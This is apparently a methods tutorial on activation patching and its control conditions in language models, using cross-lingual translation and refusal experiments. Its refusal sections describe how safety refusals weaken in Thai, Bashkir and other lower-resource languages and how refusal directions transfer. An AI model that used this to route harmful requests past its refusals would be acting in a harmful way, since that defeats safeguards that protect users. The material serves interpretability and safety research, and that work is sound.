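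Suppose the correct answer depends on two states, one for the country and one for the fact that the question is about capitals. If both are wrong in the failing run, restoring only one doesn't fix the answer, but corrupting either one in the successful run breaks it. If the model instead has two routes to the answer and either is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. A state can therefore matter even when patching it in one direction has no effect.

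The last two rows of the table are harder to fill because models usually fail in the language with less training data. A study that uses only the first two rows can't easily separate the effect of the language from the effect of copying from a successful run.

### Language and concept in Llama 2

Dumas and colleagues used these methods to test whether Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. Their donor prompt contained five worked examples in the format `Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"`, followed by a German word to translate into Italian. The recipient prompt contained a different word to translate from French into Chinese. Both prompts ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the translation.

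They ran 200 such pairs, with 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts. Many concepts have more than one name (a shop in French can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce"), so they took synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of all the synonyms' first tokens. They excluded pairs of concepts whose words shared a first token in any of the languages.

In the first experiment they replaced the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time. If the donor is translating "book" and the recipient "lemon", the typical results are:

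| Patched layer | Most likely answer | Concept from | Language from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Recipient | Recipient |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon, in Italian) | Recipient | Donor |
| After 16 | libro (book, in Italian) | Donor | Donor |

"Limone" is the surprising output, because neither prompt asks for it. By layer 12, the donor's last token apparently holds the instruction to write Italian but not yet the word to translate. The patch transfers that instruction, and the later layers then take the concept of a lemon from the recipient's prompt. From about layer 16, the donor's state also contains the concept of a book. So at this position, the model determines the output language before it adds the concept.

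A patch before layer 12 changes nothing, which could mean that the early state is unimportant or that it is the same in both prompts. Dumas and colleagues checked by taking donor states from prompts that kept the format but filled it with random words in random languages, leaving no task to infer. Patching these states at layers 0 to 11 did no harm either. But patching states from a donor prompt with scrambled characters made the correct answer very unlikely. The early state seems to mark where an answer should go, and it does so in both translation prompts.

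The order may be specific to this model and task. The stretch where the model outputs "lemon" in the donor's language was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so language and concept probably arrive closer together in those models. Dumas and colleagues also mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

This experiment never produced "书", the Chinese for "book", which would combine the donor's concept with the recipient's language. To get it, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. The concept seemed to reach the final token gradually, over layers 16 to 20, so they replaced the word's state at a chosen layer and all later ones. Starting at any layer from 0 to 15 made "书" very likely. Starting later was too late, because the final token no longer took information from the word.

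A state from a German-to-Italian prompt can therefore supply the concept for a French-to-Chinese translation. It is tempting to stop here and call the concept shared, but Dumas and colleagues identify two explanations that fit:

- The model represents the concept independently of the language, and turns it into a Chinese word at the end.
- The state represents a specifically German version of "book", and the model has a way of translating German concepts into Chinese ones.

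The second would require separate machinery for each pair of languages. That seems wasteful, but a single donor can't rule it out.

### Averaging a concept over languages

To separate the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues made several donor prompts for the same concept, with different input and output languages, and patched in the average of their states:

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} h_{i_n}^{(j)}(D_n)$$

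The donors $D_1$ to $D_k$ all translate "book", and $i_n$ is the last token of that word in donor $n$. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. As before, the patch covered a chosen layer and all later ones.

If concept and language are independent, each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_n}$, and the average is

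$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_n}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} z_{\ell_n}$$

The concept part is unchanged because it is the same in every term. Only the language parts are mixed together, and the model can get the output language from the rest of the recipient's prompt.

If representations are entangled, the German and Russian vectors for "book" have no common part for averaging to preserve, and their average may not represent any concept. The components that translate German concepts into Chinese would receive a state that is only partly German, mixed with information that other components use. Averaging should therefore make "书" less likely.

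In fact it became more likely than with a single donor. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The model may misread a word in one language, perhaps because the word is ambiguous, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake in all of them.

The gain from averaging depended on varying the languages. When Dumas and colleagues averaged over five sets of worked examples but kept German as the input language and Italian as the output language, they saw no improvement, so smoothing out quirks of the examples does not explain the gain.

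However, the choice of languages may have confounded this result. Chinese was both one of the donors' input languages and the language of the answer, so one prompt in each average contained the Chinese word for "book". The comparison with different worked examples can't rule this out as the source of the gain, because it used only German words. Körner and colleagues used a stricter design with EuroLLM, leaving English and both of the recipient's languages out of the average. For most language pairs, the patched model still translated at least as accurately as it did when simply asked for the same word. A leaked answer is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gain.

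The argument against entanglement also isn't conclusive. Suppose German and Russian have separate codes for "book" that don't conflict, say (5, 0) and (0, 5). Their average, (2.5, 2.5), contains both codes at half strength. If later layers add the two signals together, the model will still identify the concept as a book. Such a model in effect treats the codes as one, so the difference from a shared representation may not matter much in practice. But the test gives the strongest evidence against separate codes that interfere with each other.

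The patch can raise the accuracy score without making the model better at translating. Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine EuroLLM's output and found that averaging sometimes just selected a different sense of a word. The French "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model chose "attorney", the translation in the dictionary. The patch also reduced copying. Asked to translate the French "tour", the unpatched model repeated it, and the patched one wrote "tower". Both changes raise the accuracy score, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how well the languages align. The changes are still compatible with a shared concept, since averaging over languages would favour the sense most of them share.

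Dumas and colleagues also checked that the averaged state works for more than a single word. They patched it into a prompt that asks for definitions and used a separate model to score how close the results were in meaning to dictionary definitions. The results were about as good as, or better than, the definitions the tested model wrote when asked directly. Averaging over languages also helped slightly in this test.

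The translation result held in every other model they tried: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama 2 or to result from its heavily English training data.

The concepts are much less varied. They came from a list of 200 things that are easy to draw, such as a book or a lemon, and most languages have a common word for each. Dumas and colleagues did not test words without close equivalents, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues used a broader set of 398 nouns, some abstract or rare, and patching often failed for the less frequent ones. For French and Spanish input, patching produced more errors on the rarest words than ordinary translation did.

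The task may also favour sharing, because translation requires the model to connect words across languages. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) say in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, the workshop version of the paper, that claims about multilingual processing in general would need further experiments. Unlike a single word such as "lemon", a harmful request has a meaning that depends on how its parts combine, and the model has to decide how to respond to it as well as recognise it.

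## Controls with random and mismatched donors

Suppose a model names Tokyo when we ask for the capital of Japan in English, but names Osaka when we ask in Thai. We copy the state at the final colon from the English run into the Thai run, and the answer changes to Tokyo. One explanation is that the English state held the question's content, or its answer, in a form that the Thai run could use.

But the English state may have supplied only a general instruction, such as "answer in English" or "name a capital city". The later layers still have access to the word for Japan elsewhere in the Thai prompt, so they could have combined it with that instruction to produce Tokyo. The patch may also have merely disrupted the model. If something in the Thai state was making Osaka more likely, replacing that state with almost anything might have removed the error.

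A donor with different content, such as the earlier request about South Korea, reduces the ambiguity, because neither a general instruction nor a disturbance is likely to produce the answer "Seoul". The ambiguity is worst when few outcomes are possible. For example, a model either refuses or answers a request, so a patch could cause a refusal without carrying any information about what makes the request harmful.

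A control repeats the original patch with one ingredient removed. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, copied states from one small English model into another and designed each control to isolate one rival explanation. Their simplest control copied the receiving model's own states back into it. Accuracy stayed at exactly 8.84%, as it should, because a self-patch changes the output only if the patching code has a bug.

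### Random vectors

To test for mere disturbance, we can replace the donor state with a random vector of the same length, or norm:

$$r = \|v\| \, \frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

Here $v$ is the real patch, and each number in $u$ comes from a normal distribution. If $r$ has the same effect as $v$, the direction of $v$ doesn't explain the result.

The lengths have to match because a large enough push in any direction can change the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) added three random directions to a model's states. None had an effect when the push was smaller than the state, but when it was larger, one partly collapsed the model's refusals and produced 16 wrong answers out of 30. Comparing vectors of different lengths therefore risks crediting the longer one's success to its meaning. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource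 Languages* (2026) guards against this by stretching an English steering vector to the length of a multilingual one before comparing them. It also tests the stretched vector at the site chosen for the multilingual one, so that a better site can't explain the difference.

In a replacement patch, a random donor with the same length as the real donor can still move the recipient's state much further. If the recipient's state and the real donor have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, they are about 0.32 times their length apart. A random vector of that length is nearly perpendicular to both, so it is about 1.41 times their length away and moves the recipient's state more than four times as far as the real donor does. A fairer control starts from the recipient's state and moves it in a random direction by the distance to the real donor.

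Without this adjustment, random replacement often breaks the model. In Zhang and Xin's experiment, it reduced accuracy from 8.84% to zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that interventions commonly create states a model would not reach naturally, and random replacement is an extreme case. When random replacement breaks the model, a real donor can easily outperform a random one, so the comparison is a weak test.

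### When random states repair wrong answers

Real donors sometimes fail even a comparison with random ones. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) studied mathematics word problems that a model normally solved but got wrong when the prompt contained misleading material, either worked examples with wrong answers or a distracting riddle. Tai copied a state from the normal run into the misled run at one layer and counted how often the correct answer returned. For comparison, Tai patched in random numbers with the same spread as the real state. The study was not multilingual, but its method has the same structure as copying from a language where the model succeeds into one where it fails.

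| Model and misleading material | Problems | Real minus random donor (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | 22 | +3.0 | −18.2 to +27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, riddle | 60 | −8.3 | −21.7 to +5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, worked examples | 30 | +40.0 | +16.7 to +60.0 |

The real state was clearly better only in the last setting. With the riddle, the real state restored the answer in 38% of problems, while random numbers restored it in 47%. The original problem was still in the prompt, so almost any disruption seems able to weaken the riddle's effect and let the model solve the problem again. Without the random control, the 38% would have looked like evidence that the copied state contained the solution.

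As Tai points out, failing to find a difference between two sources does not prove that they are equivalent. In the first setting, the interval is so wide that the real state could have an advantage of 27 points. The riddle result for Llama 3 is more informative because its interval allows an advantage of only about 5 points.

It also helps to apply the same patches to runs that were already correct. In a smaller test of Llama 3 on the riddle problems, random states made 35% of the correct answers wrong, while states from the normal run made none wrong. On ten prompts that Llama 3 had always refused, a random patch reduced the number of refusals to six, while a state from an ordinary mathematics problem left all ten in place. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but the result shows why a change in refusal needs to be compared with a random control.

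### Donors with the wrong content or none

A random vector contains no instruction, so it is a poor test of whether a patch supplied one. Testing this requires donors that keep the instruction but not the content. Qian and Scherrer used three such donors alongside the matched donor.

It is easiest to see how they work if we write the donor state for request $i$ as $g + c_i$, where $g$ is what all the donor states have in common and $c_i$ is the content of that request. The corresponding recipient state is $g' + c'_i$. The patches then leave these states in the recipient run:

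| Patch | Resulting state | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched donor | $g + c_i$ | The general signal and the right content |
| Shuffled donor | $g + c_{\pi(i)}$ | The general signal and another request's content |
| Rescaled mean donor | $\gamma g$ | The general signal alone |
| Average-difference vector, added | $g + c'_i$ | The general signal, with the recipient's own content kept |

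The permutation $\pi$ gives each recipient the donor state from a different request. The mean donor averages over all requests, so their content roughly cancels out. The factor $\gamma$ restores the length that averaging removes:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of the donor states}}{\text{length of the average donor state}}$$

Without rescaling, a mean donor might fail just because it is too short, but rescaling also magnifies the general signal. In the invented example with three numbers, the English states (5, 1, 20) and (−5, 1, 20) average to (0, 1, 20), and the scaling factor $\gamma$ is only 1.03. Without the large third number, the average would be (0, 1) and $\gamma$ would be 5.1, making the language component about five times too strong. A mean donor is therefore a cleaner control when $\gamma$ is near 1.

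The average-difference vector is the mean donor state minus the mean recipient state. This control adds the vector to the recipient's state instead of replacing that state, so it tests whether the patch worked by erasing something. If adding this single vector reproduces the patch's full effect, the effect did not require the donor's content or the removal of the recipient's content.

If all four patches have the same effect, they are probably supplying a general signal. If only the matched donor has the effect, content is the better explanation. If there is only time for one control, the shuffled donor is the most useful because it is a real state from the same kind of run. It is about as disruptive as the matched donor and contains the same instruction, so it tests whether disruption or the instruction alone could explain the effect.

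The matched patch must be compared with the control as well as with the unpatched model. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a state from a correct run on the same prompt corrected a false answer in 8 of 24 trials, while states from other prompts did so in 6 of 48. The matched patch was significantly better than no patch (p = 0.025), but its advantage over the mismatched patch was not quite significant (p = 0.056). A single shuffle may also give an unusually strong or weak control, so it is better to draw many. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) repeats its different-item control 50 times for each model, and the matched patch outperforms all of them.

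Which donors count as mismatched depends on the claim being tested. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses shuffled donors that follow the same rule as the matched donor but contain different tokens. If such a donor still works, it must be carrying the rule or something else that the prompts have in common. Similarly, if a state from an English request about weapons made a model refuse a Thai request about fraud, that would show that the specific topic isn't needed. Both requests are harmful, so testing whether harmfulness is needed requires a mismatched donor from a harmless request.

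### A switch to English before any content

Qian and Scherrer's main experiment is the clearest use of these controls across languages. They applied all four patches to their pairs of good and bad translations in Gemma 3 4B. In six of the 22 pairs of translation directions, the target language was English in the donor prompt but not in the recipient prompt. For example, the donor prompt might be for translating a sentence from Hindi to English, and the recipient prompt for translating the same sentence from Kashmiri to Chinese.

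They compared the patched output with the correct English translation. The measure was chrF++, which scores overlap in short sequences of characters and words from 0 to 100. These are the average gains over the unpatched output, for 980 sentences:

| Patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched donor | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled donor | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Rescaled mean donor | 5.8 | 31.8 |
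| Average difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no patch gained more than 2 points. At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, with an average difference between matched and shuffled results of −0.02 points (p = 0.96). The patch therefore switched the output to English without supplying any measurable content. The model still had the sentence to translate in its own prompt, so an irrelevant donor could produce a better match to the English translation. Across the six pairs, between 68% and 94% of outputs were in English.

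The shuffled donor shows that the result at layer 16 was not a successful transfer of meaning. With only a matched donor, it would have looked like one, because the state came from a translation of the same sentence and the output became much closer to the donor's reference.

Content appeared one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both prompts asked for the same output language, so the patch could improve the translation but not switch its language. At layer 17, matched donors raised the score by 1.79 points, while shuffled donors lowered it by 2.35 and mean donors by 0.34. The gap between matched and shuffled donors was under half a point at layer 16 but over 4 points at layer 17 (p < 0.001).

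About half of that gap comes from the harm done by the wrong content. Compared with the mean donor, which has no particular content, the right content added only about 2 points. The shuffled donor is therefore good for detecting content, but the mean donor better measures how much the right content helps.

The controls also separate the effect of switching to English from the effect of content when both occur together. In the six pairs where the donor prompt asked for English, matched donors produced a gain of 36.1 points at layer 17, compared with 31.8 for shuffled donors. Most of the gain still came from the switch to English, and a smaller part came from content.

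Qian and Scherrer interpret the earlier step as a default towards English that appears before the model settles on the requested language. As further evidence, they report that when Gemma translated from English to Norwegian Nynorsk without patching, the logit-lens probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% at layer 33. But a default that was the same in every run could not explain the patching result, because copying it would change nothing. The donor and recipient states must already differ by layer 16. The donor prompts all ended with "English:", so the patch may be copying an instruction to write English that takes effect earlier than instructions to write most other languages.

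When the donor prompt asked for a language other than English, the output language switched less often than with English donors, and the switch mostly began between layers 22 and 24. At the best layer, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. A test with only English donors would have placed the choice of output language much too early for these languages.

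### Content or only the answer letter

Qian and Scherrer repeated the test on Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark with the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. They selected 943 cases in which Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, and copied the state at "Answer:" from the correct run. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

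Unpatched accuracy was only 0.10 because Qian and Scherrer had selected questions that the model got wrong. A shuffled donor therefore raised accuracy by 16 points without supplying any relevant content, which closed 21% of the gap to the 0.87 scored by the unpatched donor runs. Any patch that makes the model guess at random will appear to help on questions selected this way. The real evidence is the advantage over shuffled donors, an accuracy of 0.71 against about 0.26.

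The shuffled-donor control shows that the matched state contained something specific to the question, but this may have been just the letter of the answer. The options are in the same order in every language, so if the answer is B in English, it is also B in Khmer. By layer 17 the donor state may already encode B as the answer, and the patch could transfer that letter without any shared representation of the passage. The shuffled result is also consistent with this, because a shuffled donor that transferred its own letter would be right about a quarter of the time.

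A same-answer control, in which the donor is a different question with the same correct letter, can separate these explanations. If this donor worked as well as the matched donor, the letter would be enough to explain the result. Ravisankar and colleagues include an answer-letter control in their comprehension test.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much difference such controls can make. This English-only study copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. In one test, copying these outputs from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting times raised the score of the addition answer by 1.209. A control donor that also involved subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the increase did not show that the patch had transferred addition. The patch had moved something broad about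 the prompt that favoured several answers at once. Quirke ran the full set of controls for about eight combinations of model and task, and the heads did not cleanly transfer the computation in any of them.

### How far the layer order generalises

The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
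| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In all three, content becomes available one layer after the switch to English. This matches the order Dumas and colleagues found in Llama 2 and their observation that the two steps are closer together in newer models.

The separation was less sharp in Llama 3.1. Its switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and at layer 13 matched donors had a small but significant advantage of 0.74 points over shuffled ones, compared with a 46.6-point effect at that layer. A little content may also be present at the switch in Qwen, where the advantage was 0.95 points but not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The reading-comprehension result was even clearer in these two models than in Gemma. By the last layer, matched donors reached an accuracy of 0.99 in Qwen and 0.98 in Llama, while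 shuffled donors stayed at 0.25 and 0.23.

All these results are about a single vector at the last token. Content at that position can first change Gemma's output at layer 17, but the model may compute that content earlier. When a prompt ends with "Swedish:", later layers can also bypass the patch by reading the language name from the position before the colon, which could explain why changing the colon's state rarely switches Nynorsk to Swedish. Qian and Scherrer tested base models, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the layer numbers may not carry over to chat models.

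### Controls for features and other components

Some experiments change only part of a state, such as a few features from a sparse autoencoder or a group of neurons. If switching off 50 chosen neurons damages a behaviour, switching off any 50 might do the same. The control is to change an equal number of random components, preferably several times. They should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because the effect of random changes can depend on depth. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five random samples and finds that even random ablation has more effect in late layers.

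The same control can be applied to training. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that retraining a chosen set of neurons in Gemma 2 9B reduced the attack success rate from 10.93% to 1.59% on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. Retraining an equal number of random neurons helped only slightly, so the number of retrained neurons alone can't explain the improvement. This doesn't show that the chosen neurons handle refusal when the model runs normally.

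Qian and Scherrer used random components to check their layer order. They removed the sentence-specific features from each donor state and patched in the rest. At layer 16 this improved the match to the English reference by 4.6 points, as we would expect if the sentence's content was not yet useful there. It reduced the match by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Restoring the vector's original length made no difference.

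Removing an equal amount from randomly chosen active features was much worse at every layer, so the choice of features mattered. But the 3.6-point loss at layer 17 is weak evidence by itself, because random removal caused an even larger loss there. The better evidence for the layer order is that removing the same kind of feature helped at one layer and hurt at the next.

The random control was more revealing in Qwen, where the available autoencoders reconstruct the states poorly. The intact donor switched 63% of outputs to English. When Qian and Scherrer removed the sentence-specific features, the figure fell to 29%, but removing random features also gave 29%. The drop therefore probably came from the autoencoder's errors rather than from the loss of the sentence-specific features.

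### Swapping features between languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) asked whether features active in two languages are interchangeable. They used school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only those that a model solved correctly in all six. For each pair of languages, they found the features active in both solutions and replaced their values in one solution with those from the other. They then used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities just before the answer.

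In this experiment a small effect counts as success, so the rival explanation is that swapping the values does little harm because the model hardly uses them. Bogdanov and Huang tested this with two controls. A different-problem donor supplied values from another mathematics problem. A permuted-value donor supplied the right values but shuffled them among the shared features. If the features carry information about the problem in a common form, both controls should do more harm than the real swap.

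These are some of the results for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The numbers are the divergence per swapped feature, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and layer | Same problem | Different problem | Permuted values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 17 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

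Across seven model layers and two types of autoencoder, the real swap was less disruptive than the different-problem donor in 12 of 14 comparisons and less disruptive than permuted values in 13 of 14. The test was lenient because any difference in the right direction counted as a pass.

One of the failed controls changes how we should interpret the main result for Gemma. The model shared 87% to 96% of its active features between languages, far more than the other models. But at layer 21, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same one. Permuting the values was over seven times as disruptive, so the model depends on them. The shared features at this layer seem to represent something common to most solutions instead of the particular problem. Bogdanov and Huang attribute this failure to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features whatever the problem.

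The other two failures were both in Phi-3-mini. At layer 3, the languages shared only about 13 features, which may be too few to represent a problem. In a later layer, the real and permuted swaps gave nearly the same results.

The other models shared less. In the two Qwen models, the proportion of shared features rose from 11–16% in the earliest layers tested to 51–62% in the last. It stayed at 4–6% in Llama and 1–17% in Phi. Size does not explain these differences, since all five models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

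Bogdanov and Huang trained a second autoencoder, which they call geometry-invariant, to give similar features to solutions of the same problem in different languages. It made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer, but did not reliably make them more interchangeable. Swaps became less disruptive per feature at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of the 16 in Gemma.

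These results may be weak evidence about reasoning itself. Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the most consistently shared features were active on the full stop before the final answer or on the verb that introduces it, such as "is" in English and "ist" in German. All six languages also have plenty of training text, and excluding problems that the model failed in any language removes the cases where separate processing would be most likely to show.

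### Matching the control to the claim

A patch can pass all these controls and still work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing part of a state altered the output by activating a dormant pathway, though researchers disagree about how common this is. A random vector would probably not activate such a pathway, so the real patch could have a larger effect than the random one without showing how the model normally produces the behaviour.

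Within that limit, each claim needs a particular comparison:

| Claim about the patch | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patching code has no effect of its own | The recipient's own state | The output changes |
| The effect is more than disturbance | Random vector of matched length, at the same site | The random vector works as well |
| It carries the content of this request | Shuffled donor | Other requests work as well |
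| It carries a general instruction | Rescaled mean donor | The mean donor has little or no effect |
| One direction is enough | Average-difference vector, compared with a random vector of the same length | The added vector has little effect, or the random one matches it |
| It carries meaning and not just the answer | Different question with the same answer | That donor works as well |
| It carries harmfulness and not just a topic or a format | Harmless request with a similar topic and format | The harmless donor also causes refusal |
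| The values of shared features matter | Permuted feature values | Permuting them changes nothing more |
| These particular components matter | Equal number of random components from the same layers | The random components have the same effect |

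## Judging a result, with a worked example

Suppose a chat model with 32 layers refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests in English (95%) but only 40 of their Thai translations (20%). This example is invented. Our candidate band is layers 14 to 18. In each Thai run, we replace the last prompt token's states throughout the band with the donor's, so layer 19 receives the donor's state at that position. Then we count the refusals among the finished answers.

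The harmless donors resemble the harmful ones in wording and topic, and the random vectors move the state as far as the matched donors do.

| Donor for the Thai run | Refusals out of 200 | Rate | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| Same request in English | 140 | 70% | 0.67 |
| Different harmful request in English | 132 | 66% | 0.61 |
| Harmless request in English | 44 | 22% | 0.03 |
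| Random vector | 48 | 24% | 0.05 |

The gap between the languages is 75 percentage points, so the recovery for matched donors is (70 − 20)/75, or 0.67.

All the patches use the same Thai requests, so we can compare them request by request. Say the model refuses $b = 98$ requests with the matched donor but not with the random vector, and $c = 6$ the other way round. With $n = 200$, the difference and its standard error are

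$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 0.46, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.039$$

The 95% interval runs from 38 to 54 points, or from 0.51 to 0.72 in units of recovery. Mere disturbance can't explain a difference that large. (The conversion to recovery treats the 75-point gap as exact. Resampling the requests many times and recomputing everything would include the uncertainty in the gap.)

### Why the shuffled donor is not a null control here

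We want to know whether the band carries anything that leads to refusal. The shuffled donor is also a harmful request, so it can supply that just as well as the matched donor. If we treated the shuffled donor as a null control, we would subtract 66 from 70 and conclude that the patch did almost nothing.

The harmless donor removes what we are testing for, and with it the refusal rate stays at 22%. So the band carries a general signal to refuse, and most of its effect doesn't depend on the particular request, though some of it might. If the model refuses 20 requests only with the matched donor and 12 only with the shuffled one, the difference is 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to 10 points.

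"Signal to refuse" is deliberately vague, because the English states could encode either that the request is harmful or that the model has already decided to refuse. The ten harmful English requests that the model answered might help distinguish these, since their states may encode harmfulness without a decision to refuse, but ten is too few to be reliable.

### The step that the patch skips

As with the capital-city patches, success in this direction shows only that the later layers can use an English state in a Thai run. It does not show that English and Thai refusals share a mechanism, because the patch skips the step in which the first 18 layers would have to produce such a state from Thai text.

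Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If we start from a prompt of random words and restore only the neuron's output, the model predicts "Prize", even though the head is still copying the wrong word. The patch identifies the neuron but not the head, although the model needs both to complete a real prompt.

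In the Thai example, the early layers are in the same position as the head. We could see a recovery of 0.67 even if they never recognised a harmful request in Thai. Also, the refusal rate is 70% only when an English translation of each request runs alongside the model, and it remains 20% without the translation.

### Running the patch the other way

To test the skipped step, we can copy Thai states into English runs. The recipients should be harmless, because the model already refuses nearly all the harmful English requests. Suppose it refuses 2% of 200 harmless English requests without a patch, 80% with states from harmful English requests, and 25% with states from harmful Thai ones. The English donors provide the reference for recovery, because they show how much a patch at this site can achieve when the donor is in the right language:

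$$\frac{25 - 2}{80 - 2} = 0.29$$

This is less than half of the 0.67 in the other direction, though the two recoveries use different references, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The later layers can use the English signal in a Thai run, but harmful Thai requests mostly fail to produce a signal that works in an English run. We would also want harmless Thai donors as a control. If they caused many refusals too, the refusals might come from putting a Thai state into an English run, not from harm.

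The 25% is 50 refusals from 200 donors, and the explanation for it depends on which donors produced them. Suppose 36 came from the 40 Thai requests that the model refuses anyway, and 14 from the other 160. Then a Thai request usually either produces a working signal or doesn't, and the rate is low because most don't. If the 50 refusals were instead spread evenly over the 200 donors, a better explanation would be that Thai requests in general produce a weak signal, which only occasionally crosses the threshold for refusal.

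A low recovery could also mean that Thai requests produce a strong signal in a form that English runs can't use. Copying states from harmful Thai requests into runs on harmless Thai requests would test this. If the copied states caused refusal much more often in the Thai runs than in English runs, the form of the signal would explain the low recovery.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a similar asymmetry in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each language, Ivanova computed a refusal direction, the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding the English direction to runs in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41%, so the later layers could use the English direction in Bashkir. But removing the Bashkir direction from English runs raised compliance only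 from 5% to 6%, whereas removing the Belarusian direction raised it to 93%. The comparison between adding the English direction and removing the Bashkir one is not exact, because they are different interventions, but the results are what we would expect if harmful Bashkir requests produced little of the state that English refusals depend on.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

The 70% in the first table is evidence that an English state is sufficient to cause many refusals in Thai. It doesn't show that the model needs the band when it refuses a Thai request on its own.

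We can already test this with the harmless donors. We patched their states into all 200 Thai runs, including the 40 in which the model refuses without a patch. If those refusals depended on the band at the last token, a harmless state should have stopped most of them. The total rose slightly, to 44, but the patch could have stopped some refusals and started others, so we need to check individual requests. If 37 of the original 40 refusals remained, ordinary Thai refusals would hardly depend on the state we replaced.

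This can be true even though states from the same 40 requests usually cause refusal in English runs. Later layers may also get the signal from earlier token positions. A necessity test on harmful English requests, with harmless English donors, might give a different result. If English refusals fell from 95% to 30%, the band would be important for refusal in English but mostly dispensable in Thai.

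Even a partial drop can understate what a component normally contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that take over when another is disrupted. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the drop in the output would have reflected only about 30% of the component's normal contribution.

### A null result in one place

A state can matter even if patching it has no effect, because the model may need several states at once. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* has an example in English. Its prompts give a familiar word a new meaning, such as "small means big", and the model must then give a synonym of "small". The usual meaning interferes, which lowers the score of "big" relative to a word like "tiny". The donor prompt replaces "small" with a neutral word, which removes most of the interference.

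The experiment patched three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the same word in the question. These are the recoveries for two of the five models:

| Positions patched | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined word | 0.07 | −2.46 |
| New meaning | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Word in the question | 0.30 | −2.35 |
| Defined word and question | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| All three | 1.05 | 0.99 |

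In Qwen, patching only one copy of the redefined word made the results much worse, probably because the definition and the question were no longer about the same word. Patching both copies fixed nearly everything. Someone who patched only one position at a time would have concluded that none of them could help.

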